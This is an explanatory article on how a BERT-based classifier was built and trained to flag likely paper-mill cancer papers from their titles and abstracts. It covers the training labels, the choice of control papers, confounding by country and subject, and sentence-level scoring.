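# How the QUT cancer paper-mill detector was built and trained

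## Paper mills and the idea of detecting them from text

The QUT cancer paper-mill detector is a computer model that reads the title and abstract of a cancer research paper and scores how closely they resemble those of known paper-mill products. A paper mill is a business that produces low-quality or fabricated manuscripts and sells them, or authorship of them, to researchers. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) described the model in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, published in the medical journal The BMJ. They trained it on 2,202 retracted papers that a public database lists as paper-mill products, then ran it on about 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%.

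"QUT", for Queensland University of Technology in Australia, is a shorthand label for a project that also involved researchers elsewhere. Adrian Barnett of QUT is the corresponding author. The first author, Baptiste Scancar, and David Causeur work in Rennes, France, and Jennifer Byrne works at the University of Sydney. QUT's press release (2026) named only Barnett and credited the others as "an international team of collaborators".

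### What a paper mill sells

Some mills sell places on the author list before publication and then handle submission and peer review for the buyers. Others wait until a journal has accepted the manuscript and then add the paying authors, according to *Retracted papers originating from paper mills* (Candal-Pedreira, Ross and colleagues, 2022). The price can depend on the buyer's position in the author list. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022) described further alleged services: datasets for clients to use in their own manuscripts, peer reviewers with false contact details, and replies to critics after publication. It also cautioned that researchers had published very little empirical work on mills, so much of this picture rests on journalism, interviews and inference.

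The likely buyers are people who must publish but lack the time, training or facilities to do research. Hospital doctors with publication quotas are the standard example. Consistent with this, 909 of the 1,182 retracted paper-mill papers that Candal-Pedreira and colleagues examined had a first author based at a hospital.

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. The paper usually stays online, marked as retracted, and the journal issues a notice that may not give the reason. Candal-Pedreira and colleagues dated the first retraction for paper-mill involvement to 2016, and in 2021 such cases made up 772 of 3,544 retractions. After buying the publisher Hindawi, Wiley later retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers over two years and closed 19 journals. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over two decades, most of which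 therefore remain in the literature as ordinary research.

### Templates

Paper mills earn more when they produce plausible manuscripts quickly and cheaply, but laboratory work is slow and expensive. Byrne and Labbé (2016), in *Striking similarities between publications from China describing single gene knockdown experiments*, estimated that the core experiments in one common kind of cancer paper would take six months to a year. Given reported prices of US$1,600 to $26,300 for a manuscript in China, they concluded that genuine experiments could cost more than buyers would pay. A mill can avoid the laboratory costs by inventing data, and can avoid much of the writing by reusing a template in which it swaps terms such as the gene or cancer type.

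Research on human genes suits paper mills. Byrne and colleagues noted that there are about 40,000 genes to choose from, and a writer can pair each with many cancer types and a standard set of experiments. The datasets are small enough to invent with basic text and image software. Byrne and Labbé proposed a "theme and variations" model, in which a little-studied gene is the theme and different cancers are the variations. Few reviewers know such a gene well enough to spot errors. If a mill submits the variations at about the same time, plagiarism software may have no earlier text to match them against.

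Their evidence began with one gene, TPD52L2, which Byrne and other colleagues had first reported in 1998. Over the next 18 years, only 19 papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, mentioned it in a title or abstract. Yet in less than a year, across 2014 and 2015, four journals published five similar papers on it from Chinese teams with no apparent authors in common. All five described knockdown experiments, in which researchers use a short RNA sequence to suppress one gene and observe how the cells grow. The papers presented their main experiments in the same order, and four had figures with similar bold lettering.

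There were also errors that real experiments should have exposed. A knockdown needs a control, an RNA sequence that targets no gene. One team listed the same sequence as both the treatment and the control, which should have produced no difference, and still reported a clear effect. The journal later retracted the team's paper. According to the retraction notice, a biotechnology company had carried out the experiments.

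Byrne and Labbé looked for more such papers using intertextual distance, which measures how much two texts differ in their words and word frequencies. A distance of 0 means the texts have the same words at the same frequencies, and 1 means they have no words in common. Across 4,094 papers from one journal, the average distance was 0.65, and only 1% of distances fell below 0.55. Among 15 suspicious papers (the original five and ten others chosen partly by eye), the average was 0.44.

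That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Byrne and Labbé chose the 15 for their similarity and all of them used the same technique. They got stronger evidence by searching Google Scholar for the RNA sequence that some of the five papers had misused as a control, regardless of the surrounding text. Besides the original five, they found 24 papers they could read, on 17 genes. All 24 misused the sequence in the same way and were within a distance of 0.5 of the suspicious set. These papers shared both a laboratory error and a way of writing, although their authors had little apparent connection.

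In all, Byrne and Labbé identified 48 highly similar papers. They did not attribute them to mills, writing that there was "presently no definitive explanation" for the similarity. They compared whole papers, which averaged about 3,400 words in the suspicious set. Scancar and colleagues hypothesized that templates extend to titles and abstracts, which contain far less text.

### Other warning signs

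Paper mills can leave traces besides wording, and investigators can check some of these as matters of fact. They look for duplicated images, such as one photograph presented as the result of two experiments. They also check reagents, the materials an experiment uses. A program named Seek & Blastn compares the RNA and DNA sequences in a paper with the genes they supposedly target. Byrne and colleagues reported that screening more than 11,700 articles with the program and then checking them manually had found 712 with wrongly identified sequences. Honest laboratories make such mistakes too, but it is hard to explain as an accident when a reagent for a human gene matches no human gene.

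"Tortured phrases" are a different kind of textual evidence. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov coined the name in 2021 for awkward rewordings of scientific terms, which can arise when someone runs copied text through paraphrasing software to disguise it. The science writer Nina Notman cites "amino corrosive" for "amino acid" and "cruel temperature" for "mean temperature". Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener searches 130 million papers for such phrases, using a list that had more than 7,500 entries by September 2025. It publicly lists only papers that contain at least five of them, and volunteers then examine those papers by hand.

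An investigator can point to any of these signs on the page, but similarity to a template is harder to show. Every sentence in a templated abstract may be grammatical, plausible and correct in its terminology, so the abstract looks suspicious only because it resembles many others. An editor reading one manuscript at a time is unlikely to notice the resemblance, which is the argument for using a program that has processed thousands.

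### What a text classifier does

A text classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort texts into categories. For this one, the developers collected and labelled texts from retracted paper-mill papers and from papers they presumed to be genuine. During training, the program repeatedly predicts a text's label, compares it with the correct one and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. Scancar and colleagues used BERT, a language model published by Google researchers in 2018, which turns text into numbers that reflect each word's context. Barnett compared the detector to "a scientific spam filter" in QUT's release.

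Intertextual distance uses a fixed formula, whereas a classifier learns from the examples which features separate the two sets. This makes it more sensitive to subtle patterns, but the features it learns may have nothing to do with fraud. If the two sets differ in topic or in the authors' first language, the classifier can learn that difference instead.

The classifier gives each new text a score, typically between 0 and 1. The developers choose a threshold above which the model flags a paper, and can then describe its performance with three measures. Sensitivity is the share of paper-mill papers that the model flags. Specificity is the share of genuine papers that it does not flag. Accuracy is the share of all papers that it classifies correctly.

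Suppose that a test contains 1,000 papers, 100 from mills and 900 genuine, and that the developers try two thresholds (the figures are invented):

| Threshold | Mill papers flagged | Genuine papers flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 80% | 95% | 93.5% |
| 0.8 | 60 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 60% | 99% | 95.1% |

Raising the threshold cuts false alarms from 45 to 9 but doubles missed mill papers from 20 to 40. Accuracy still rises because most papers in the test are genuine. A program that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate here. Scancar and colleagues chose their threshold to favour specificity, accepting more missed papers to get fewer false alarms.

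According to QUT's release, the model "correctly identified suspicious papers 91 per cent of the time", which reads as sensitivity. But in The BMJ, 91% is the model's accuracy on one test set, where its sensitivity was 87%.

### Earlier detectors and the path to publication

Titles and abstracts had already been used to look for signs of paper mills. In 2022 Adam Day of Clear Skies, a data company in London, introduced Papermill Alarm, a deep-learning tool trained on known paper-mill articles. Chemistry World reported that it checked whether a manuscript's title and abstract were similar in style to those articles, and that Day found such similarities in about 1% of the studies in PubMed. By 2025, according to Notman, the tool was using network analysis to combine several kinds of check into one score, and Day estimated that around one in 50 papers had mill-like patterns. Both figures are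 far below the 9.87% for cancer research, but they come from a different tool and a much broader literature, so the gap alone does not show that either tool's estimate is wrong.

Scancar and colleagues cite three 2025 publications by academic groups working on similar methods. Bless and colleagues found more word repetition and a less varied vocabulary in retracted papers. Fletcher and Stevenson, in *Predicting retracted research*, presented a dataset and machine-learning methods for predicting retraction. This is a broader target than mill involvement, since journals also retract papers for honest error. Chen, Fu, Freedman and colleagues designed *Pub-Guard-LLM* to detect fraudulent biomedical articles and generate explanations for its classifications. Scancar and colleagues describe this earlier work as cross-disciplinary and say nobody had tested the approach in cancer research.

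The QUT researchers restricted the model to original cancer research articles. If mills write separate templates for each subject and type of article, the patterns should be easier to learn from a single kind of paper. They left out literature reviews and clinical trials, which they thought would need separate models. Their approach was new in combining this narrow focus with a screening of almost all the field's literature in PubMed.

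The team downloaded the PubMed records in March 2025 and posted a preprint, a version not yet peer reviewed, on bioRxiv on 3 September. OncLive's *Concerns escalate with the fundamental integrity of scientific peer reviewed literature* lists it under the title "Revealing the paper mill iceberg". Three days after the preprint appeared, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) ran a one-line item on a model that flagged almost 10 percent of the cancer literature "as being paper mill papers". The BMJ published the peer-reviewed article on 29 January 2026. Its title refers more cautiously to "potential paper mill publications", and the authors call flagging "a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct".

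## The papers used as examples of fake and genuine research

To develop the model, Scancar and colleagues assembled 4,404 labelled papers, of which 2,202 were retracted paper-mill papers and 2,202 were controls that they presumed to be genuine. Because the two sets are the same size, the model cannot score well by labelling every paper genuine.

### From 64,457 records to 2,202 papers

The paper-mill examples come from the database of Retraction Watch, a non-profit that began in 2010 as a blog about retractions. In June 2025 the database had 64,457 records. Scancar and colleagues kept only retractions of papers in PubMed, excluding corrections, expressions of concern (a journal's warning that a paper may be unreliable) and other notices. They then selected the 5,657 papers whose recorded reasons for retraction included "Paper Mill".

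Of these, 2,270 also appeared in the team's collection of about 2.6 million original cancer papers. For 68 of them the retraction notice had replaced the original text. The team removed those, leaving 2,202.

The team had to remove the 68 texts because the model could have learned from them to look for words such as "retracted", which would not help it find mill papers still in the literature. González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), whose method for cleaning PubMed data the team followed, took the same precaution in *The landscape of biomedical research*, a map of 21 million abstracts arranged by similarity of text. They also had to exclude abstracts that broke off mid-sentence, because their language model grouped these together and created false clusters on the map.

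### What the "Paper Mill" tag means

Retraction Watch introduced the tag on 16 February 2021 for papers "believed or known" to come from a mill, and its staff assign it. Journals had been retracting such papers since 2016, so the staff must have tagged older retractions afterwards.

The definition changed on 28 February 2025, a few months before the team took its data. Under Retraction Watch's current wording, the tag applies when a journal, publisher or institution states that a paper came from a mill, or when the paper is in a list of mill papers. Staff may also use it when they identify "multiple paper mill criteria" themselves. The definition does not specify the criteria or how many a paper must meet.

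Candal-Pedreira and colleagues, who obtained their data from Retraction Watch, described the evidence its staff use in more detail in 2022. Some retraction notices name a paper mill, while others mention a "third party editing service", which the staff treat as a euphemism for one. Sometimes a journal retracts many papers at once and explains in an editorial that they resemble papers by different authors. The staff also use PubPeer, a website where readers post concerns about published research, and lists of probable mill papers compiled by the investigator Elisabeth Bik and others. According to Retraction Watch (2023), the staff also consult institutions' misconduct findings and sometimes press reports, and may revise the reason for a retraction when they get new information.

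The evidence behind the tag therefore varies widely. A publisher may have investigated one paper and concluded that a mill wrote it, while another may have only a vague retraction notice and an entry on a volunteer's list. Both get the same tag, and so the same label in the model's training data. Retraction Watch also records several reasons for most retractions, so a tagged paper may have others, such as duplicated images or compromised peer review, which the label leaves out.

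Scancar and colleagues describe the tag more narrowly, as the staff's interpretation of the publisher's retraction notice, while the definition and Candal-Pedreira's account both include other sources. On either description, Scancar and colleagues are right that the tag "likely reflects varied levels of evidence", because publishers have no uniform way of investigating fraud.

In machine learning, such labels are called noisy because some are wrong and the developers do not know which. Candal-Pedreira and colleagues acknowledged "some risk of misclassification" in their reply to reviewers, published by The BMJ (2022). Scancar and colleagues assumed for training that every tagged paper came from a paper mill, but accepted that some labels may be wrong. They do not estimate the error rate in their main text.

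The effect of wrong tags depends on the kind of error. If 5% of the tags were wrong, or 110 papers, and those papers had nothing in common, the model would find no consistent pattern in them and would learn mostly from the other 2,092. Systematic errors would do more harm. If an editor retracts a paper partly because it resembles other suspect papers, an honest paper written to a common formula may end up with the tag, and the model would then learn to repeat the editor's mistake. Some journals do cite resemblance as grounds for retraction, so part of the training data may depend on the same kind of judgment that the team wanted to automate.

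### Which mill papers the set represents

The tagged papers are also a selected group, since someone had to suspect each one and a publisher had to act. Ladher (2022), a research editor at The BMJ, sent Candal-Pedreira and colleagues a decision letter that included two relevant reviews. Lex Bouter, a professor of methodology and integrity in Amsterdam, asked them to make very clear that retracted mill papers may differ substantially from those still in the literature, which may be the large majority. Sabina Alam, who oversees publishing ethics at Taylor & Francis, noted that retraction notices vary in detail between publishers.

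Candal-Pedreira and colleagues agreed with Bouter in their reply in The BMJ and offered two explanations. The retracted papers may involve more flagrant misconduct. Editors have also come to associate mills with China, hospitals and basic research, and they use those characteristics to decide which papers to examine. Mill papers without those characteristics are then less likely to be noticed and retracted, which makes the association look stronger than it is.

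Publishers also differ in how hard they look for misconduct. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), an analysis of 46,087 retractions, notes that a publisher's record depends on its "willingness and capacity to act" as well as on how much misconduct it has published. Wiley, through its subsidiary Hindawi, is the most frequent publisher in the model's training data, followed by Spandidos Publications and Informa, the parent company of Taylor & Francis. Wiley's position must be partly due to its mass retraction of Hindawi papers. A publisher that had published as many mill papers but investigated none would have contributed no examples.

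The papers date from 2007 to 2024. Most appeared between 2013 and 2023, with a peak in 2022. Very recent mill papers are probably under-represented because retraction is slow. Candal-Pedreira and colleagues found a median delay of almost two years between publication and retraction.

Most of the authors are at Chinese institutions, although Scancar and colleagues do not give the exact share in their main text. Candal-Pedreira and colleagues studied an earlier set of 1,182 papers from all subjects, of which 96.8% had authors at Chinese institutions. The share is lower for retractions of all kinds, but still more than half, according to Chemistry World's *More than half of all retracted papers are from China, analysis finds* (2026), which reports on the analysis of ten publishers.

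The papers also cover a narrow range of subjects. Their titles often mention lung cancer, microRNAs (short molecules that reduce the activity of particular genes) and long non-coding RNAs (longer molecules that do not carry instructions for making a protein). Lung, liver, colorectal, gastric and brain cancers appear most often. Most of the papers are about cancer biology or treatment, and diagnosis is the next most common topic. Many report gene research or other work done before any trial in patients.

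Scancar and colleagues expect the model to detect the features of the mill papers in its training set, not those of mill papers in general. They kept a second collection, compiled by image-integrity experts, for testing.

### How the team chose the controls

To find genuine papers, the team looked for groups in which it expected few paper-mill products, using the journal's prestige and the country of the first author's institution as guides. Verifying 2,202 papers individually was impractical, since an investigator might have to inspect each paper's raw data, reagents and images, and perhaps question its authors.

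| Controls | Share of the 2,202 | Reason for including them |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from Chinese institutions in *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal* | 101 papers (5%) | To reduce the risk that the model would treat Chinese authors' English as a sign of a mill |
| Highly cited Taiwanese cancer papers | 600 papers (28%) | Taiwan is mainly Mandarin-speaking but has only one recorded paper-mill retraction in the cancer corpus |
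| Randomly selected papers from Sweden, Finland and Norway | 33% | These countries have no recorded paper-mill retractions |
| Randomly selected papers from other countries in the same four journals | 33% | The team used publication in a high-impact journal as a proxy for quality |

The controls include 701 papers from China and Taiwan to help the model distinguish signs of fraud from the phrasing of native Mandarin speakers. Without these papers, almost every abstract by a native Mandarin speaker in the training data could have been a mill paper. A model that relied on phrasing shared by honest and dishonest authors would now make mistakes during training and have to adjust.

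However, neither group gives the model examples of how an ordinary researcher in a Mandarin-speaking country writes up an ordinary result. *Cell* and the other three journals publish ambitious laboratory research and reject most of what they receive. Researchers who publish in them are likely to have more money, more collaborators and more help with their English than most researchers in China. The team took the 600 Taiwanese papers from the most cited ones in OpenAlex, an open index of research publications, so they are also unusually successful.

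Scancar and colleagues selected the Nordic papers at random and do not mention restricting them to particular journals, so these papers may include more routine work. But Sweden, Finland and Norway are known for studies that follow whole populations through national health registers. An abstract about cancer rates among Swedish nurses, for example, has little in common with one about a microRNA in lung cancer cells.

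These proxies vary in how strongly they indicate that a paper is genuine. It would be difficult for a mill to get a cheap, templated manuscript into *Cell*. Publication in a high-impact journal, more loosely defined, is weaker evidence, because 350 of the 1,182 retracted papers in Candal-Pedreira's study had appeared in journals in the top quarter of their category by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Scancar and colleagues found a growing number of flagged papers in leading journals and concluded that impact factor has an important limitation as a proxy for research quality. That limitation also applies to their method of choosing controls, though less so for four journals as selective as these.

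A country's lack of recorded retractions is weaker evidence. If editors look for mill papers mainly among submissions from Chinese hospitals, they will find few from Norway even if some exist. There is no particular reason to suspect the Nordic papers, but some could still have come from mills.

In June 2025, the team also manually checked every control on PubPeer and removed any paper with a reported problem. This probably caught some bad papers, especially in the four well-known journals, which have many critical readers. A little-read paper may have no PubPeer comments only because nobody has examined it. Scancar and colleagues describe the controls as "proxies for quality research, not verified genuine papers".

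### Why not a random sample?

Drawing the 2,202 controls at random from the cancer corpus would have been simpler and would have given a realistic mix of countries, journals and subjects. Chinese institutions account for about 19% of the corpus, so a random sample would have contained about 414 of their papers instead of 101, and most would have come from much less exclusive journals.

The controls would also have included undetected mill papers. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate that mills produced 3% of papers in biology and medicine. At that rate, about 66 of the 2,202 controls would have been fakes labelled as genuine. If the true rate in cancer research is 10%, the number would be 220. These errors would have been concentrated in the subjects that mills favour, so the model would have been trained on the same template labelled as a mill product in one paper and as genuine research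 in another.

The team preferred cleaner labels, which made the two sets less alike. Two factors are confounded when they vary together, so that one cannot tell which of them is responsible for a result. In this training set, whether a paper is fake or genuine is confounded with country, prestige and subject. A typical mill example is a gene study from China in a mid-ranking journal, while a typical control is a Nordic paper on almost any aspect of cancer or a *Molecular Cell* study from a leading laboratory.

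Country alone could separate the two sets well. Suppose that 90% of the mill papers had a first author in China (an invented figure, but a plausible one given the share in Candal-Pedreira's study). A rule that labelled every paper from China as a mill product, and every other paper as genuine, would correctly label 1,982 of the 2,202 mill papers and mislabel only the 101 Chinese controls as fake. Its accuracy on the whole collection would be 93%, although it would contain no information about fraud. The model does not receive the authors' affiliations, so it could only approximate this rule from clues in the text. The team's analysis of errors helps to answer whether it does so.

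The model could also use a paper's subject as a shortcut. If microRNA studies are common among the mill papers and rare among the controls, the word "microRNA" is useful to the model whether or not the sentence around it came from a template. Publication date may be another shortcut, because the mill papers fall mostly between 2013 and 2023, while the team drew controls from a corpus that begins in 1999, and fashions in cancer research changed over that time. Scancar and colleagues do not describe matching the controls to the mill papers by subject or year in their main text. Matching would have removed these shortcuts, because every mill paper on microRNAs in lung cancer, for example, would have had a presumed genuine counterpart. But the team would then have had to find genuine papers in the areas where it is hardest to be sure that a paper is genuine.

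### A paper that neither set represents

A surgeon at a provincial hospital in China might suppress one little-studied gene in stomach cancer cells, measure how fast they grow, check the gene's activity in tissue from 60 patients, and publish the result in a mid-ranking journal. The experiments would be real and competently done, but the study would be routine. The surgeon would report in the abstract that the gene is more active in tumours than in healthy tissue, that suppressing it slows the cells' growth, and that it may be a target for treatment.

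A mill working from a template could produce nearly the same abstract, since the template imitates studies of this kind. The surgeon's paper resembles the retracted set in subject, setting and probably phrasing. Like the controls, it reports genuine work, but a reader cannot see that in the abstract. The Chinese controls come from four elite journals, the Taiwanese controls are highly cited, and the Nordic controls come from a different research culture. If the model gave high scores to every honest paper like the surgeon's, it would make few errors in training, so training would do little to correct those scores.

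Papers that pose this problem are easy to find. González-Márquez and colleagues examined a small region of their map where PubMed listed 45 of 422 papers as retracted. They read 25 of the others, chosen at random. The titles followed a common pattern, in which a named microRNA affects osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, by targeting a named gene. The papers also had similar structures and figures, and 24 of the 25 had authors at Chinese hospitals.

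González-Márquez and colleagues considered such papers suspicious enough to investigate. They found some support for this when Retraction Watch later opened its database to the public, which revealed another 3,572 retracted papers that PubMed had not marked, mostly in the areas of the map they had already identified. They also cautioned that a paper in such an area is not necessarily fraudulent. Some of the 25 may be mill products, and others may be honest studies of a popular subject in a conventional format. An abstract may not contain enough information for even a good model to distinguish them.

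The choice of controls can also cause the model to miss fabricated papers. A more sophisticated mill might sell a client in Europe a paper on an unusual subject, written in fluent and varied English. That paper would resemble the controls more than the retracted set, and the model would probably pass it. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that their strategy may sharpen the contrast between genuine and fabricated texts while limiting the model's ability to detect "more nuanced cases of fabrication".

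The QUT team acknowledges that treating articles from selected journals, or from Taiwanese and Nordic teams, as stand-ins for genuine research "is open to criticism", although they consider that retraction data support it. They also say that they included only a limited number of Chinese papers and did only limited human checks of the labels. They propose that future researchers verify a larger and more diverse set of Chinese publications by hand. This would give the model examples like the surgeon's paper and let the team measure how often the model wrongly flags them. The existing tests cannot measure this well, because their controls came from the same kinds of source.

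## How the model reads a title and abstract

The model's only input is a paper's title and abstract. It does not receive the full text, figures, data, reference list or authors' names. Scancar and colleagues also had each paper's journal, publication date, subject terms and first author's affiliation from PubMed. They used such details to choose the controls and break down the results, but did not give them to the model.

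A classifier that reads only titles and abstracts can't make most of the checks that investigators make by hand. In the TPD52L2 papers, for example, the misused control sequence and the similar figures were in the body of the articles, so such a classifier would have had only the wording of the titles and abstracts to use.

The team used only titles and abstracts because these are usually available, whereas publishers keep many full texts behind paywalls. This made it easier to collect training examples and possible to screen millions of papers. The team expects that adding the full text, or selected sections of it, could improve the model.

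Leaving out affiliations keeps the model from using country as a direct shortcut, though Scancar and colleagues do not mention fairness as a reason for the omission. By contrast, in *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025), Chen, Fu and colleagues tested classifiers that took the title, abstract and metadata, including the authors, as one continuous input. They found that processing the metadata with an additional model could help. Such information may well help predict retractions, but using it means an honest paper's score can depend on who wrote it.

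The QUT team removed all journal-specific formatting from the abstracts. The main text does not list what this covered, but it probably included headings such as "Background" and "Results". Many medical journals require these headings, while *Cell* prints its abstract as a single paragraph. More than a third of the controls came from *Cell* and three other elite laboratory journals, so the model could have used the headings to tell many controls from mill papers without learning anything about fraud.

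The team also reports removing abstracts shorter than 250 or longer than 4,000 tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks), which it says made up less than 1% of the total. These limits probably refer to characters. *Cell* restricts its abstracts to 150 words, so a minimum of 250 tokens would have excluded most of the *Cell* papers the team used as controls.

### How BERT turns text into numbers

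A neural network calculates with numbers, so the text has to become numbers first. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. A common word such as "cancer" has its own token. The software splits a rarer word such as "osteosarcoma" into several shorter pieces that are in the vocabulary, so it can process gene names and technical terms that have no token of their own.

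Scancar and colleagues used the "uncased" version of BERT, which converts all text to lower case. This discards a little information in gene research. By convention, researchers write a human gene's symbol in capitals (TPD52L2) and the mouse version with only an initial capital (Tpd52l2), and uncased BERT cannot distinguish the two symbols.

Each token in the vocabulary has a list of 768 numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. BERT adds other numbers that encode the token's position in the input. Without them, BERT could not distinguish "the gene suppresses the tumour" from "the tumour suppresses the gene", because both contain the same tokens.

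The lists then pass through 12 layers of calculation, which adjust each token's numbers according to the tokens around it. The main operation is self-attention. For each token, the layer calculates how much weight to give every token in the input, then combines their numbers in those proportions. For example, the word "culture" in "We kept the cells in culture for 48 hours" starts with the same numbers as it would in a sentence about Renaissance culture. As the layers mix in information from "cells" and "hours", its numbers come to reflect the laboratory meaning.

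BERT interprets each token using the words on both sides of it. OpenAI's first GPT model, which Devlin and colleagues used for comparison, used only the words to the left. Unlike a program that writes text one word at a time, a classifier has the whole text from the start, so it doesn't need that restriction.

### Pretraining on hidden words

The version of BERT that the QUT team used has about 110 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Devlin and colleagues at Google had already set them through pretraining, a long first stage of training on general text. They used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, without human labels.

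In the main pretraining task, the software selected 15% of the tokens at random, and BERT had to predict them from the rest of the passage. Given "Knockdown of the gene inhibited the ___ of cancer cells", a well-trained model should assign a high probability to "growth" and a low one to "furniture". To do this consistently, it has to encode a lot about grammar and which words go together. The software replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a blank marker. For the other 20%, it substituted a random token or left the original in place, because the text BERT processed in later use would contain no blanks.

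BERT was also trained to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original document, as it did in half the pairs. The finished model was right 97% to 98% of the time.

Neither pretraining task involved research fraud. Pretraining matters because a few thousand abstracts are far too few to set 110 million parameters from scratch. The team started from the public version of BERT, which could already represent English, and used the labelled examples only to adapt it.

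### Fine-tuning and the cost of a wrong answer

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on labelled examples of one task. To fine-tune BERT, the team added a classification head, a small final layer that converts BERT's output into a prediction. BERT places a special marker at the start of every input, and by the last layer the 768 numbers representing it depend on all the other tokens. In Devlin and colleagues' design, the head multiplies these numbers by one set of weights for each label. With two labels, "paper mill" and "genuine", this design has 1,536 weights.

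The model produces a raw score for each label, and a standard formula called softmax turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, raw scores of 2.0 for "paper mill" and 0.5 for "genuine" become probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18.

A new head starts with arbitrary weights, so its first predictions are useless. Training improves them by reducing a quantity called the loss, which measures how far each prediction is from the correct label. Scancar and colleagues do not name their loss function in the main text. The usual choice for two labels, and the one that Devlin and colleagues' formula amounts to, is binary cross-entropy:

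loss = −[y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a paper-mill example and 0 for a control, and p is the model's calculated probability that the example is from a paper mill. For a paper-mill example, the loss is −ln(0.9) = 0.11 if p is 0.9 and −ln(0.1) = 2.30 if p is 0.1.

A confident mistake therefore produces about 20 times as much loss as a confident correct answer. After each small batch of examples, the training software shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Devlin and colleagues' procedure adjusts all of BERT's parameters as well as those of the head, so fine-tuning can change both how the model represents a phrase and how much weight the phrase has in the final prediction.

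### One sentence at a time

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the standard software cuts off anything beyond that. A long abstract would lose its end, where authors usually give their main results and conclusions. *A Narrative Review on the Application of Large Language Models* describes a BERT-based system that Mutinda and colleagues built to extract the main elements of clinical trials from PubMed abstracts. The system worked well except on statistical analyses, and they suspected that the 512-token limit was partly responsible.

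Scancar and colleagues split every title and abstract into sentences to avoid losing text. For training, they gave each sentence the label of its paper, so the model received every sentence of a retracted mill paper as an example of mill writing and every sentence of a control as an example of genuine writing. To screen a new paper, the model calculates a probability for each sentence. The paper's score is the mean of these probabilities.

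The table shows the calculation for a made-up paper on a made-up gene, XYZ1. The scores are also invented and do not indicate which phrases the real model associates with paper mills.

| Part of the paper | Text | Probability of "paper mill" |
|---|---|---|
| Title | XYZ1 promotes the growth and invasion of gastric cancer cells | 0.94 |
| Sentence 1 | Gastric cancer is one of the most common cancers worldwide. | 0.71 |
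| Sentence 2 | The role of XYZ1 in gastric cancer remains unclear. | 0.88 |
| Sentence 3 | We measured XYZ1 activity in tissue from 60 patients. | 0.62 |
| Sentence 4 | Tumours had higher XYZ1 activity than adjacent healthy tissue. | 0.83 |
| Sentence 5 | Knockdown of XYZ1 inhibited cell growth and invasion. | 0.93 |
| Sentence 6 | Two patients withdrew consent, so we excluded their samples. | 0.18 |
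| Sentence 7 | XYZ1 may be a target for the treatment of gastric cancer. | 0.91 |

The eight probabilities add up to 6.00, so their mean is 0.75. The model would flag the paper at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Without the sentence about withdrawn consent, the mean would be 0.83 and the model would flag the paper at either threshold.

The 512-token limit did not require the team to split every abstract. A 250-word abstract might be 350 or 400 tokens, depending on how many technical terms BERT has to break up, so many abstracts would have fitted whole. The team could have split only the longer ones, perhaps into two overlapping parts. The only reason Scancar and colleagues give for splitting is to avoid losing text, but it also has other effects, some of them useful.

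Splitting abstracts into sentences produces many more training examples. If an abstract has about ten sentences, the 3,082 papers in the training set supply roughly 30,000. These examples are not all independent, since sentences from one abstract share a subject and an author, but the model has to make a prediction from each part of the text. A model that received whole abstracts could reach the right answer from a single giveaway phrase and learn little from the rest.

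Splitting the text into sentences also hides the length of the abstract. *Cell* and similar journals print short abstracts, so a model given the whole text could have learned that shorter ones tend to be genuine. A model that processes one sentence at a time cannot do this directly, though it can still pick up differences in sentence length.

### Sentences with the wrong label

A retracted mill paper can contain ordinary sentences. "Gastric cancer is one of the most common cancers worldwide" is true, and honest researchers often write it. Labelling that sentence as mill writing because of the paper it came from adds errors to the training data, on top of those from any mislabelled papers.

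The loss function limits how far a sentence common to both sets can mislead the model. If the same opening sentence occurs in 30 mill papers and 20 controls, the model has to give it the same probability every time, and the total loss is lowest when that probability is 30/50, or 0.6. With enough examples, the model can therefore learn that a sentence is common in both sets and give it a middling score. It does less well with a harmless sentence that happens to occur only in mill papers, because nothing in the training data indicates that it is harmless.

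Every sentence counts equally in the mean, so middling scores still affect the paper's classification. For example, a mill abstract might have three template sentences that score 0.98 and seven uninformative sentences that score 0.5. The mean would be 0.64, so a threshold of 0.8 would miss the paper despite its three very high scores.

Using the highest sentence score instead of the mean would catch an abstract that only partly follows a template, but it would also cause many more false alarms. If each sentence of a genuine paper had a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold, and the chances were independent, about 18% of genuine ten-sentence abstracts would be flagged. One unusually high score has little effect on a mean. Averaging was therefore a sensible choice for a team that wanted few false alarms, and its main drawback is that it can miss mill papers that use a template for only part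 of the abstract.

The training data may also be unbalanced at the sentence level. The team used equal numbers of mill papers and controls, but the paper's main text does not give the number of sentences from each. If mill abstracts averaged ten sentences and controls seven (invented figures), 59% of the training sentences would carry the mill label. The model would then tend to score an uninformative sentence at about 0.59 instead of 0.5. A higher threshold can compensate for such a shift.

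A paper's score is an average of sentence probabilities, from a model trained on a collection in which half the papers were mill products, so a score of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance that the paper came from a mill. Scancar and colleagues suggest that combining the sentences in other ways might improve the model, as might calibration, which adjusts scores to match observed frequencies. After calibration, about three quarters of papers with a score of 0.75 would be mill products, provided that the papers used for calibration resembled those being screened.

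### What the model cannot detect between sentences

Self-attention works only within one input, so no information passes between the sentences of an abstract. Suppose a mill adapts a lung cancer template for a client who needs a paper on liver cancer, but forgets to change one sentence. The abstract then describes an experiment on lung cancer cells and draws a conclusion about liver cancer. A human reader could notice the contradiction, but the model cannot compare the sentences, and each is unremarkable by itself. Scancar and colleagues list incoherence between sections among the known traits of paper-mill articles, but their model cannot use that trait even when it shows in the abstract.

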